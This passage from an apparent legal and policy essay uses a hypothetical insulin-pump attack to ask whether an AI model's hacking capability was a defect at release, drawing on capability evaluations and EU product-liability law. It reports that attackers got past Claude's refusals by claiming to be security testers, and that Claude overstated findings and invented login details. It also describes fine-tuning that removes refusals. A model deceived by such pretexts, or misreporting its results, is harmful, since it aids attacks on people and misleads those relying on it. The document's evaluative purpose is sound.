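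To calculate the horizon, AISI runs the model on many tasks of known length. It fits a curve to the model's success rate, which normally falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 80%. A model sometimes fails at tasks shorter than its horizon and often succeeds at longer ones, and an attacker who accepts one success in ten can attempt much longer tasks.

According to AISI's later study, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the field also seems to be moving faster when models are tested with the larger budget. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

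The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, so the estimate is longer than any task the models attempted, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It had also said earlier that without the 2.5-million cap its best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The sixfold rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours, with the same weights, is more reliable evidence because both numbers fall within the range of the test.

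### Simulated attacks on whole networks

The tasks behind these horizons are small and self-contained. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* instead used two simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, where an agent has to complete a sequence of steps. One imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, and the other imitates an industrial control system and has 7. AISI ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, at different budgets.

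Increasing the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent. At 10 million tokens, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps on the company network. A 59% increase would bring that to about 15.6 steps, or roughly half the attack. The best single run reached step 22. On the industrial system, which is more similar to a medical device, the most recent models averaged fewer than 1.5 of the 7 steps.

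Newer models soon went further. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10. It also found that no model completed the company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. The Mythos result came from a newer version than the one AISI first tested, so some of the improvement came from changes to the weights rather than elicitation.

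These ranges are easier than a real attack because nobody defends the simulated networks and the agent starts with access to them. Estimates of how long a human expert would need are also uncertain. AISI's original study estimated 14 hours for the company network, while its later article gives about 20.

### Where more computing added little

More tokens do not help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow on five tests outside hacking. They ran every task ten times, telling the model in half of the runs whether its answers were right. Averaged over the models, the gains beyond the usual budget were these:

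| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
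| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The small gains on the two software tests came from less than doubling budgets that were already large. When AISI compared 1 million tokens with 10 million on the same tests, it found an improvement of about 25%, so computing does matter there.

HealthBench is the exception, since its scores hardly changed when the computing budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack. A model that gives medical advice cannot check its answers this way. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens among ten shorter attempts, the chance that at least one answer was good enough rose from 50% to 78%. Someone still has to recognise the good answer, though, which a patient usually cannot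 do.

HealthBench does little to help the producer in the pump case, because a hacking agent can often tell at once whether a command has worked. HealthBench would be more relevant if the pump gave no sign of having received a command and the attacker had no second pump to practise on.

Older models also gained less from larger budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller budgets than their successors generally did. AISI and Irregular saw the same difference on hacking tasks and date the change to about November 2025. Before then, many models lost track of the task or failed to recover from a mistake, and more tokens mostly just added cost. In 2024, METR's agents had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens. A tester who stopped at that point on similar tasks probably missed little then,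 but could miss a great deal today. However, newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### Big Sleep

Google's Big Sleep, the successor to Naptime, is the clearest early example outside the test suites of a released model doing something new with better tools. In October 2024, it used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program that many other programs use. Google's researchers had already been testing the same model in Naptime that June. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they heard of it, before it reached an official release.

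Google Project Zero (2024) collected recent changes to SQLite, discarded the trivial ones, and asked its agent to look for problems related to a particular change. This gave the agent an easier task than searching a large program with no clue, though the flaw it found was only loosely connected to the change it started from. When one experiment failed because a component was missing, the agent found a substitute and continued. It also used knowledge of SQLite that it must have acquired in training, so it could skip some of the research that human experts would have needed.

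The team then checked whether fuzzing, a conventional method that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs, would have caught the flaw. It did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. But the general-purpose fuzzer they used is poorly suited to database queries, and the team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably have been at least as effective as the agent. Google had reason to make the result look impressive, so this caution makes its account more credible.

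Big Sleep is good evidence of the kind of latent capability that matters to a court. The write-up describes tools and prompts but no further training, and Naptime's scores show that weaker models gained far less from a similar scaffold. However, Google had not announced beforehand that Gemini 1.5 Pro could not do this, and one success does not show how often the model would succeed. Google Cloud has since credited Big Sleep with helping to stop attackers who were about to exploit another SQLite flaw. Google's intelligence about the attackers also contributed in that case, so it is stronger evidence of the whole operation's capability than of the model's.

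### The 2025 espionage campaign

A year after Big Sleep, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described attackers using AI in a similar way. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and identifies it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

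The attackers contributed little technology of their own. They relied mostly on open-source tools that security testers already use, and wrote code to connect those tools to Claude and carry results from one stage to the next. Anthropic judged that this integration was new but the individual techniques were not. If so, much of the skill came from a model that anyone could pay to use.

It is harder to tell whether the capability was latent, because Anthropic names no version of the model, reports no comparison with a weaker model in the same framework, and does not say what its tests before release found. The attackers also got round Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security firms testing defences, so the campaign may have exposed a weak safeguard rather than an unknown capability. Anthropic says it had expected these abilities to develop but was struck by how quickly they did so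 at scale, which suggests it had foreseen the kind of harm but not when it would happen.

Claude's mistakes limited the campaign. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. The figure of 80 to 90% measures how much of the work the AI did, not how much of it succeeded. Anthropic is the only source for this account. The episode embarrassed the company but also advertised its product's capabilities, and its report recommends AI for defence.

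### Could earlier models find what Mythos found?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Critics soon argued that older or smaller models could have found them too. If they were right, products already on the market had the capability, but eliciting it required a better scaffold or more money.

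Fort showed each of eight models only the faulty piece of FreeBSD code, and all eight recognised the flaw. A reader then gave one of the small models the repaired code, and it reported a flaw in that too. Fort reran six models three times on both versions and published the results. Every model found the flaw in the faulty code every time. On the repaired code, three were wrong every time, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three runs. Models that called all code faulty would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test, so that score is much weaker evidence that they can detect flaws than it first seemed.

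In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing a flaw and asked them to find it. It ran each model eight times on each of two flaws, and none of the 80 runs produced a fully correct finding. On the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 identified the wrong part of the code as the flaw in every run. When Semgrep narrowed the input to the right function, it identified at least two of the flaw's three elements every time.

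The two sets of results are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them. Current models can often explain a flaw when shown the right few lines, and a scaffold can show them those lines by going through a program one function at a time. This produces a large number of false alarms unless something tests each suspected flaw. Neither company tried a full agent that could run the code and check its guesses, so Semgrep's failures show the limits of a plain prompt, not of the models.

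Both companies also have a commercial interest in their conclusions. Fort concludes that the system matters more than the model, and AISLE's system works with many models. Semgrep concludes that models do best when software that scans code by fixed rules first picks out the suspicious places, and it sells such software. Both may be right, but neither company would have gained much from finding that a customer needs only Anthropic's model.

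Niels Provos came closest to a realistic test, in an August 2026 article on the APNIC Blog. Provos, a security researcher, had added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998. His open-source scaffold divides an investigation among several agents, which keep a shared journal, look for possible flaws by reading the code, and then try to confirm them by running code. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scaffold identified the OpenBSD flaw but could not demonstrate it. Provos then demonstrated it by manually guiding Opus 4.6. Because he knew the answer and chose the code, this part of his work is weak evidence that the models would have found the flaw unaided.

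After Provos improved the scaffold, it found unreported flaws and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. It found one of the flaws with Opus 4.6. It found another, which had been in a library for 18 years, when Provos changed only the model, to GLM 5.1, a Chinese open-weight model. These results are stronger evidence than the earlier ones because nobody knew the answers, so nobody could have given them away. The model still mattered, since a smaller one could not operate the scaffold at all.

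Provos did some of the later confirmation by hand, and he is promoting a tool he built. He is withholding the names of the affected projects until their developers have dealt with the flaws, so outsiders cannot yet check his findings. Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. If Provos's account is accurate, a released model could already find old and well-hidden flaws for anyone who built a good enough scaffold.

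The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, before Provos's article appeared. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between finding a flaw and exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. People in the dispute had often conflated these two skills. The review found clear evidence of an advance in exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of this skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

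The evidence that Mythos is better than earlier models at finding flaws is mixed. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched more. A rough check comes from curl, a program for transferring data. Its code is among the most thoroughly examined in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

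The critics therefore have a good case on finding flaws but a poor one on exploiting them, because none of the tests of older or smaller models carried an attack through to the end. An attacker who wants to disable an insulin pump has to find a flaw, unless someone has already published one, and then exploit it. A model's success at finding flaws alone doesn't show that it could have injured the wearer.

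## Did the defect exist when the model was released?

The model in the insulin pump case failed every test before its release in March 2027, and in December an attacker used it to stop the pump. The wearer will argue that it was defective all along:

1. The weights have not changed since release.
2. The weights fix what the model can do.
3. A product with such a dangerous capability lacks the safety people may expect.
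4. So the defect existed at release.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. Under the rules the European Parliament and Council adopted, the wearer can bring a claim without proving that the defect existed at release. The wearer has to prove that the product was defective. The producer can then try to prove that the defect probably arose after release, and the wearer can answer that defence with this argument.

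### Have the weights changed?

This is easy to check for an open-weight model. An expert calculates a hash (a short fingerprint of a file) for the March release and for the attacker's copy. If even one weight differs, the hashes will almost certainly differ too. If the hashes match, the copies are the same, and the expert can test either one for the defect.

Customers of a hosted model see only its name, and the producer can change the weights behind that name without telling them. The claimant therefore needs the producer's records. The product may also include more than the weights, such as filters that screen requests and limits on how much a customer may spend. In variant A, only the token budget has grown. If every customer could have bought that budget in March, the product is the same. If the producer raised the limit in June, it changed the product, even though the weights are the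 same.

In variant C the premise is false, because someone trained the weights further.

### Do the weights fix what the model can do?

The weights determine how the model responds to every possible input. In that sense, the March file already determined how often the model would succeed with December's scaffold and budget. But it also determined whether the model would copy out a finished attack program if given one, so the claimant must also argue that the model contributed enough to the success.

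The capability also depends on the pump. Suppose the pump's maker introduced the flaw in a June update. No model could have exploited it in March, but the released model may already have had the general skill of finding and exploiting such flaws. That skill should be enough for the claimant, since no safeguard would be specific to one flaw in one pump. But the expert should then run the March weights without information that appeared later, such as a published description of the flaw. If the model succeeds only with that description, the capability came partly from the publication.

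A court would also have to decide where the model ends and the software around it begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the definitions in the EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI providers, leave unclear where a system's boundaries lie when several components work together.

Article 7(2)(d) of the Product Liability Directive reduces the problem by requiring a court to consider "the reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products" that people can be expected to use with it. A scaffold is a product because it is software, and producers expect customers to put general-purpose models into scaffolds. The court should therefore judge the March model as it would behave in the kinds of scaffold people were likely to build. The producer cannot dismiss a command line and a loop as something a stranger added. This reasoning does not extend to a scaffold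 that contains a finished attack on this pump, because the danger then comes from the scaffold.

This reading goes a little beyond the examples lawyers usually give. The European Law Institute agrees that the provision lets a court assess a product as part of a network, but mainly discusses protecting a product from bad data and harmful software. A scaffold that makes a model more capable is a less obvious case.

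### Is a dangerous capability a defect?

The fact that a model has a capability does not make it defective, because a defect is a legal judgement about how safe a product ought to be. A kitchen knife is not defective just because it can kill. Google's Big Sleep used an attacker's skills to make SQLite safer, and if those skills were themselves a defect, every model that has them would be defective.

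The producer can also point out that the attack was a crime. Under Article 7(2)(b), courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use. The preamble to the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) extends this to some misuse, such as misuse by a machine operator who loses concentration. But it also describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and an attack on a pump is unlawful, though it may be predictable.

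The claimant has two answers. First, the passage about lawful behaviour explains a different rule, which presumes a defect when a product obviously malfunctions. Second, Article 7(2) requires courts to consider all the circumstances, not just foreseeable use. These include the product's presentation, such as a producer's advertising that its model refuses to help with attacks. These answers should keep criminal misuse in the assessment, but not every crime committed with a model is evidence of a defect.

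The claimant therefore has a better case if the alleged defect is a missing safeguard. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes commercial distributors' liability this way, as covering foreseeable harm from defective safety features or a lack of adequate safeguards. For a hosted model, the safeguards might include training it to refuse such requests, watching for suspicious accounts and limiting long unsupervised runs. The third premise then becomes the narrower claim that a model with this capability and without these safeguards is less safe than people may expect.

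Lawyers disagree about how to decide which safeguards people may expect. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, argues that a court can judge a design only by comparing the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice makes this comparison, and the English High Court leaned towards it before Brexit. France's Cour de cassation has refused to make it for medicines. The European Law Institute considers the matter open until the Court of Justice of the European Union rules. The Institute suggests that a claimant might need to show only that the software poses a risk people can reasonably expect it not to pose, without showing that anyone could have built it differently.

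If a court does weigh drawbacks against benefits, the safeguard matters much more than the capability. Removing the model's hacking skill would also make it worse at repairing software. A safeguard that made the model refuse to disable a device somebody is wearing would inconvenience legitimate users very little, although security researchers who test pumps would need another means of access.

The producer's best reply is that nobody can expect a safeguard against an unknown danger. Wagner gives this some support by treating foreseeability as part of the concept of defect, so that a manufacturer is liable only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable at the relevant time. But the producer tested the model on a dangerous hacking task before releasing it, so it had thought of this kind of harm. Training a model to refuse such requests takes about the same effort whether or not the model could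 carry them out, so 20 failed runs were a poor reason to skip that training. The development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) covers the separate question of whether anyone could have discovered the capability itself.

A missing warning is a weaker basis for the claim. According to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The pump's wearer would never have read the warning, and it might have given an attacker the idea for the attack.

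### New features and unexpected behaviour

Article 7(2)(c) requires courts to consider a product's "ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. The European Law Institute concludes that if a product becomes dangerous because its manufacturer designed it to learn, the ability to learn may itself be the defect. That ability existed at release, so the manufacturer cannot argue that the defect came later.

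Most language models do not fit this description well, because their weights stay fixed during use. The claimant could argue that a model "acquires new features" when someone connects it to tools, as its producer intended. That reading is possible, but the corresponding passage in the preamble is about learning algorithms, and a court could easily limit the provision to products that change themselves. The claimant should rely mainly on Article 7(2)(d), which deals directly with products used together.

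*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests, in producers' favour, that a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning might lie beyond its manufacturer's control, so the maker of a therapeutic chatbot would probably not be negligent if the chatbot unexpectedly advised a patient to self-harm. This is hard to reconcile with the final Directive, under which liability does not depend on negligence. Under Article 4(5), a product is within the "manufacturer's control" if the manufacturer makes or authorises changes to it, or can supply updates. A producer can therefore have control over a model even if it cannot predict what the model will do.

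### Which date counts?

A court has to determine which date's safety standard applies and by what date the defect must have existed. For the standard, Article 7(2)(e) uses the day the product reached the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it afterwards, the day it left that control. According to the German government's notes to its bill, if the manufacturer still has control when the damage occurs, the standard is that of the day of the damage. If the damage occurs in December 2027, a court would therefore judge a hosted model by the safety people could expect that month, and an open-weight model that left the producer's control in March by the safety they could expect in March.

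The standard may well rise in those nine months. Suppose that in the summer other attackers use long unsupervised runs to damage medical devices, and most producers start to limit such runs. A hosted model without a limit might then meet the March standard but not the December one, even though its code hasn't changed.

Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective solely because a better product or an update exists or comes later. If the producer released a safer model in September, that alone would not make the March model defective. The claimant in the pump case can also point out that the model helped somebody injure the wearer. If the court has other reasons to find a defect, the safer model could still be evidence of what was technically possible.

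### The producer's defence and its exception

Under Article 11(1)(c), a producer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market, or that it arose later. The producer does not have to rule out every other possibility. But the 20 failed runs are weak evidence that the defect was absent, because none of them used December's budget or scaffold. Because the weights do not change over time, an expert in 2028 can settle much of this by running the March file under December's conditions. If the run succeeds and the scaffold did not supply the attack, the model already had the capability in March.

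Article 11(2) limits the manufacturer's defence that the defect arose later because expectations rose. The manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect is due to software, a related digital service, missing safety updates or a substantial modification, provided that the cause is within its control.

The law firm Freshfields describes the new rules as the end of the "factory gate principle" for digital products, under which a manufacturer was liable only for defects present when the product left the factory. Wagner explains the change on the basis that liability follows control. Manufacturers used to lose control of a product when they sold it, but now they can often alter it remotely for years. In Wagner's view, the change makes the date for assessing defects later but does not allow courts to judge with hindsight.

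The exception does not make a harmless product defective or bring every third party's software within the producer's control. In the preamble's example, a manufacturer advertises a television with a video app that the customer must download from another company, and the manufacturer is liable for a defect in the app, even one that arises after the sale. By contrast, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. A producer whose model accepts requests from any scaffold has therefore not consented to all of them. It probably has consented to a particular scaffold if it presents that scaffold as part of its own product.

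### Who controls a downloaded model?

A hosted model stays under the producer's control for as long as the producer runs it. The producer can replace the weights overnight, and every customer, including an attacker, then gets the new version.

It is much less clear who controls downloaded weights. Article 4(5)(b) refers to the "ability to supply" updates and does not mention whether anyone installs them. Read literally, this could cover any producer still in business, since it can always put a corrected file on its download page. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) explains that a model still receiving updates counts as under its provider's control. It also quotes Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, who objects that this idea of control ignores how software works, because developers keep changing it and its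 features depend on how people use it.

The Bundesregierung's notes support a narrower reading. They link control through updates to a manufacturer's continuing influence over the product, and explain the later date by the manufacturer's continuing ability to prevent harm. A phone maker has this influence if its phones install updates automatically. The producer of an open-weight model has almost none over a copy on an attacker's computer, since the attacker has good reason to keep the old file. Similarly, under the preamble, a manufacturer is not liable for missing safety updates if their supply or installation is beyond its control.

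A corrected set of weights may also not be an update. A software update usually replaces part of a program that the customer keeps using. A producer that retrains a model normally publishes a complete new file, which looks more like the "better product" of Article 7(3).

The narrower reading is more convincing for downloaded weights because it fits the rule's purpose. But the literal wording favours the claimant, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the question. The answer could differ between copies of the same model. A producer that distributes its open weights inside a self-updating app keeps control of the copies in the app but loses control of the copies people download separately.

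It is also unclear when control ends. In its comment on an earlier draft, *Stellungnahme Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), the German digital industry association Bitkom asked for a rule that control ends at the latest when the manufacturer or its licensor discontinues the software. The government's February 2026 bill contained no such rule. A producer that announces the end of support for a model but could still publish a new version cannot be sure that its control has ended.

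Many open-weight licences expressly allow anyone to modify the weights. Under Article 4(5)(a), a manufacturer also has control over modifications that it authorises, so on a literal reading such a licence could make the producer answerable for every altered version. Under the preamble, failing to forbid something is not consent, but this applies to connections and components, not to modifications, and an express permission goes further than silence anyway. The text does not settle the question, but a court would more likely require consent to a particular modification, because a general permission gives the producer no influence over what people do with the weights.

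### The American rule

American law usually requires the product to have been defective when it left the seller. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts also requires the product to reach the user without substantial change, and the official comments place the burden of proof on the injured person. The Restatement (Third) likewise judges defects as of the time of sale or distribution. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an American claimant loses on this point, whereas in Europe the producer's defence fails.

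The rule made sense for physical goods. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola*, a 1944 Californian case that Wagner counts among the landmarks of product liability, a waitress injured by an exploding bottle had to show that nobody had damaged it after the company delivered it. With open weights, an expert can prove the equivalent in seconds by comparing the fingerprints of the released file and the one that was used. The claimant still has to prove that the design was defective on the day of release. Courts in most American states decide that by weighing the design's risks against its benefits, so the argument about safeguards is as important there as in Europe.

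A hosted model never leaves the seller in the ordinary sense. A court could treat the March launch as the moment of sale, or treat each session as a new supply, which would make December the relevant date. The Directive avoids this difficulty by using control as the test. In America the claimant may have to rely more on duties that arise after the sale.

### A lock and a bag of blood

Suppose a burglar opens a lock with a pick that nobody had invented when the lock was sold. The lock has not changed, so its weakness was there from the start. But if it resisted every pick known at the time, it may well have been as safe as people could expect. This analogy favours the producer, because a hidden weakness at release need not be a defect.

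The lock analogy breaks down because a lock is meant to keep burglars out, and under the Directive a protective product's failure to protect counts towards finding it defective. In the pump case, the pump failed to keep the attacker out, so the preamble's passage about a third party exploiting a vulnerability fits the pump's maker much better than the model's. The model is more like the pick, or an automatic pick that a company sells to locksmiths and everyone else. The analogy also fails because the new pick itself provides the ability to defeat the lock, whereas a scaffold may be little more than a loop and a command line, with most of the ability in the model.

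The comparison with donated blood favours the claimant. If a donor carries a dormant virus, the blood is infected when it is donated, even if the patient falls ill years later. In 2001 an English court applying the 1985 directive held that blood infected with hepatitis C was defective, even though for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. Failure to detect a defect therefore does not show that it was absent.

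The comparison with virus-infected blood shows that a capability can exist before anyone can detect it, but it doesn't show that the capability is a defect. Removing the virus only improves the blood, while removing a model's hacking skill would make it less useful to people who defend computers. The virus also needs only the patient's body to cause harm, while the model needed someone to choose a victim, write a request and pay for the tokens.

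### The pump case

In Variant A, the producer loses on this question. Unless the attack succeeded by a fluke, the capability existed at release. If a safeguard was missing in both March and December, and people could have expected it in March, its absence was a defect from the start. If people came to expect it only later, Article 11(2) stops the producer from using the timing as a defence, because the model was still under its control. The same applies if the producer raised the budget limit. The claimant still has to show that the safeguards fell short of what people could expect in December 2027.

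In **variant B**, the answer depends on what the scaffold contributed. If the capability was already latent in the March weights, so was any defect in them, and the producer's defence fails even if it lost control of the model on the day of release. If the scaffold supplied the attack, the model was not defective on this ground. The claimant will find it harder to name the missing safeguard than in variant A, because nobody can monitor or cap a downloaded model, and users can train away its refusals. The claimant may have to argue that the producer should have removed the capability in training or kept the weights private, either of which would also have disadvantaged legitimate users.

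**Variant C.** The producer's case is strongest here, because the file that carried out the attack did not exist in March. If the further training taught the model the capability, the defence should succeed, unless a court treats an open licence as consent to the modification. If a little training only brought out a capability the released weights already had, the producer probably could not show that the defect arose later. The claimant would then have to argue that a model so easily made dangerous was already less safe in March than people could expect.

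## What testing before release can and cannot find

The 20 failed runs in the pump case are weak evidence partly because there are so few of them. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will fail all 20 independent runs about 12% of the time. The producer could have reduced that uncertainty by paying for more runs, but it could not have tested the model in March with a scaffold that nobody invented until December.

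### How developers test

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from an AI safety non-profit, divides a capability test into four steps: choosing a measure of the risk, building a substitute task, eliciting the model's best performance on it, and extrapolating to the real risk. In practice, a developer has to do rather more:

1. It writes a threat model, which states who might cause what harm and with what resources. For the pump, this might be one person with ordinary programming skills and a few thousand dollars.
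2. It builds tasks that stand in for the harm, such as an attack on a pump on a laboratory bench.
3. It chooses a scaffold and tools. It often also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes the released version refuse.
4. It sets a token budget for each run.
5. It repeats every task, because a model that fails once may succeed the next time.
6. It may train the model further on similar tasks, to bring out skills that prompts do not reach.
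7. It adds a safety margin. For instance, it might treat the model as dangerous once it completes half of an attack, because a better-equipped attacker may manage the rest.

Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 on running influence campaigns and judged it far from able to run one on its own.

OpenAI carried out most of these steps before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played an adversary who could not build such a model but knew how to retrain one and could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it on 264 hacking exercises in which it could use a command line and a web browser. They kept a set of professional-level exercises for the final test.

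After the hacking training, the model's score on the professional exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and on simulated networks every version scored zero unless it had hints. Training on biology improved performance more, partly because the original model had refused to answer some of the questions. In both fields the retrained model remained below OpenAI's o3 overall, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

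Wallace and colleagues also list what they may have missed. Their training data included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. A good scaffold can sometimes compensate for these, so using only simple ones left a gap in the test.

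### What a series of failures proves

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that n failures leave open at 95% confidence, one sets that chance to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When the number of runs, n, is more than about 30, this is close to 3 ÷ n. The table gives the result for several values of n, and the chance that a tester would miss a capability with a true success rate of 0.5%.

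| Runs, all failed | Highest true rate still possible | Chance of missing a 0.5% capability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 98% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 299 | 1% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

McFadyen and colleagues ran each model five times on each hacking task. That is enough to compare models across 71 tasks, but a model that fails a task all five times might still succeed at it almost half the time.

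After release, the number of attempts can grow very quickly. If the true success rate is 0.5%, 100 test runs have a 61% chance of missing the capability, but 1,000 attempts by users have a 99% chance of producing at least one success. A single attacker needs 200 attempts on average to succeed, while a tester needs 598 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a success. For any low success rate p, the tester needs about three times as many attempts as the attacker, because the attacker needs 1 ÷ p on average and the tester needs about 3 ÷ p.

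All of these figures assume independent runs under the same conditions as the attack. If the scaffold lacks a tool that the task requires, the model will fail however many runs are done. The 14% in the pump case is therefore an upper limit only on the model's success rate in the producer's scaffold at 2.5 million tokens.

Some success rates are too low for any affordable test to rule out. Kaur (2026) sets a modest standard in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A test that finds no harmful results should at least halve the odds that their true rate is p rather than half of p. Even 100,000 runs cannot meet that standard if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur's examples are harmful answers to prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to hacking attempts.

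Using better testers can help more than adding runs. In another of Kaur's examples, a skilled team would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 entries to provide the same evidence about a harm that occurs once in a thousand prompts. But it is hard to know whether the team's success rate is 90%. The team can measure it on models already known to be dangerous, but may do much worse against a new kind of capability.

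Testers who want to know the most a model can do may also prefer a few closely supervised runs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for this approach, pointing out that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. In a small sample, a person can help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a crashed server or a puzzle meant to keep out bots. One success is then enough to show that the model has the capability, but a few failures are only weak evidence that it doesn't.

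### What larger tests cost

A hacking run of up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, and no run cost as much as $60. At that average, 20 runs cost about $200 and 100 runs about $1,000. The next table shows the cost of ruling out various success rates on one task with 95% confidence. Its last column assumes that the price rises in proportion to the token limit, so a run of up to a billion tokens costs $200.

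| Rate to rule out | Runs needed | Cost at 50 million tokens | Cost at 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $290 | $5,800 |
| 1% | 299 | $3,000 | $60,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $300,000 | $6 million |

These are rough figures for a single task, and prices differ between models. A hundred tasks would cost a hundred times as much. The table also leaves out the cost of the experts who build the tasks and read the results.

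Even so, some gaps cost very little to close. By the same arithmetic, the producer's 20 runs of 2.5 million tokens each cost about $10 in total. If the attacker in variant A used 50 million tokens, the producer could have done all 20 runs at that budget for about $200.

Each further percentage point on AISI's hacking tasks took more tokens than the last, which makes larger token budgets harder to justify. But McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they compared on these tasks were still improving when the tests ended at 50 million tokens.

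Irregular, AISI's partner in these experiments, suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At small budgets this is high because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one to test, since an economical attacker would choose it. An attacker determined to harm one person may spend much more.

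Rare successes are also more worth testing for when an attacker can fail repeatedly without consequence, such as when practicing on a pump at home. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. They thought this many tries might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

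Money can buy longer runs, more runs, more tasks, all the published scaffolds and further training by known methods.

### What money does not buy

A tester can copy every scaffold that exists but not one that someone will invent after release. The tester also has to stand in for the attacker, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer can find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". Open weights make testing harder because outsiders can also change the model itself. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says developers must consider a range of later versions, including ones that people have fine-tuned, compressed or merged with other models. It calls tests with hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. Such tests cover some of those versions, but nobody can try every combination.

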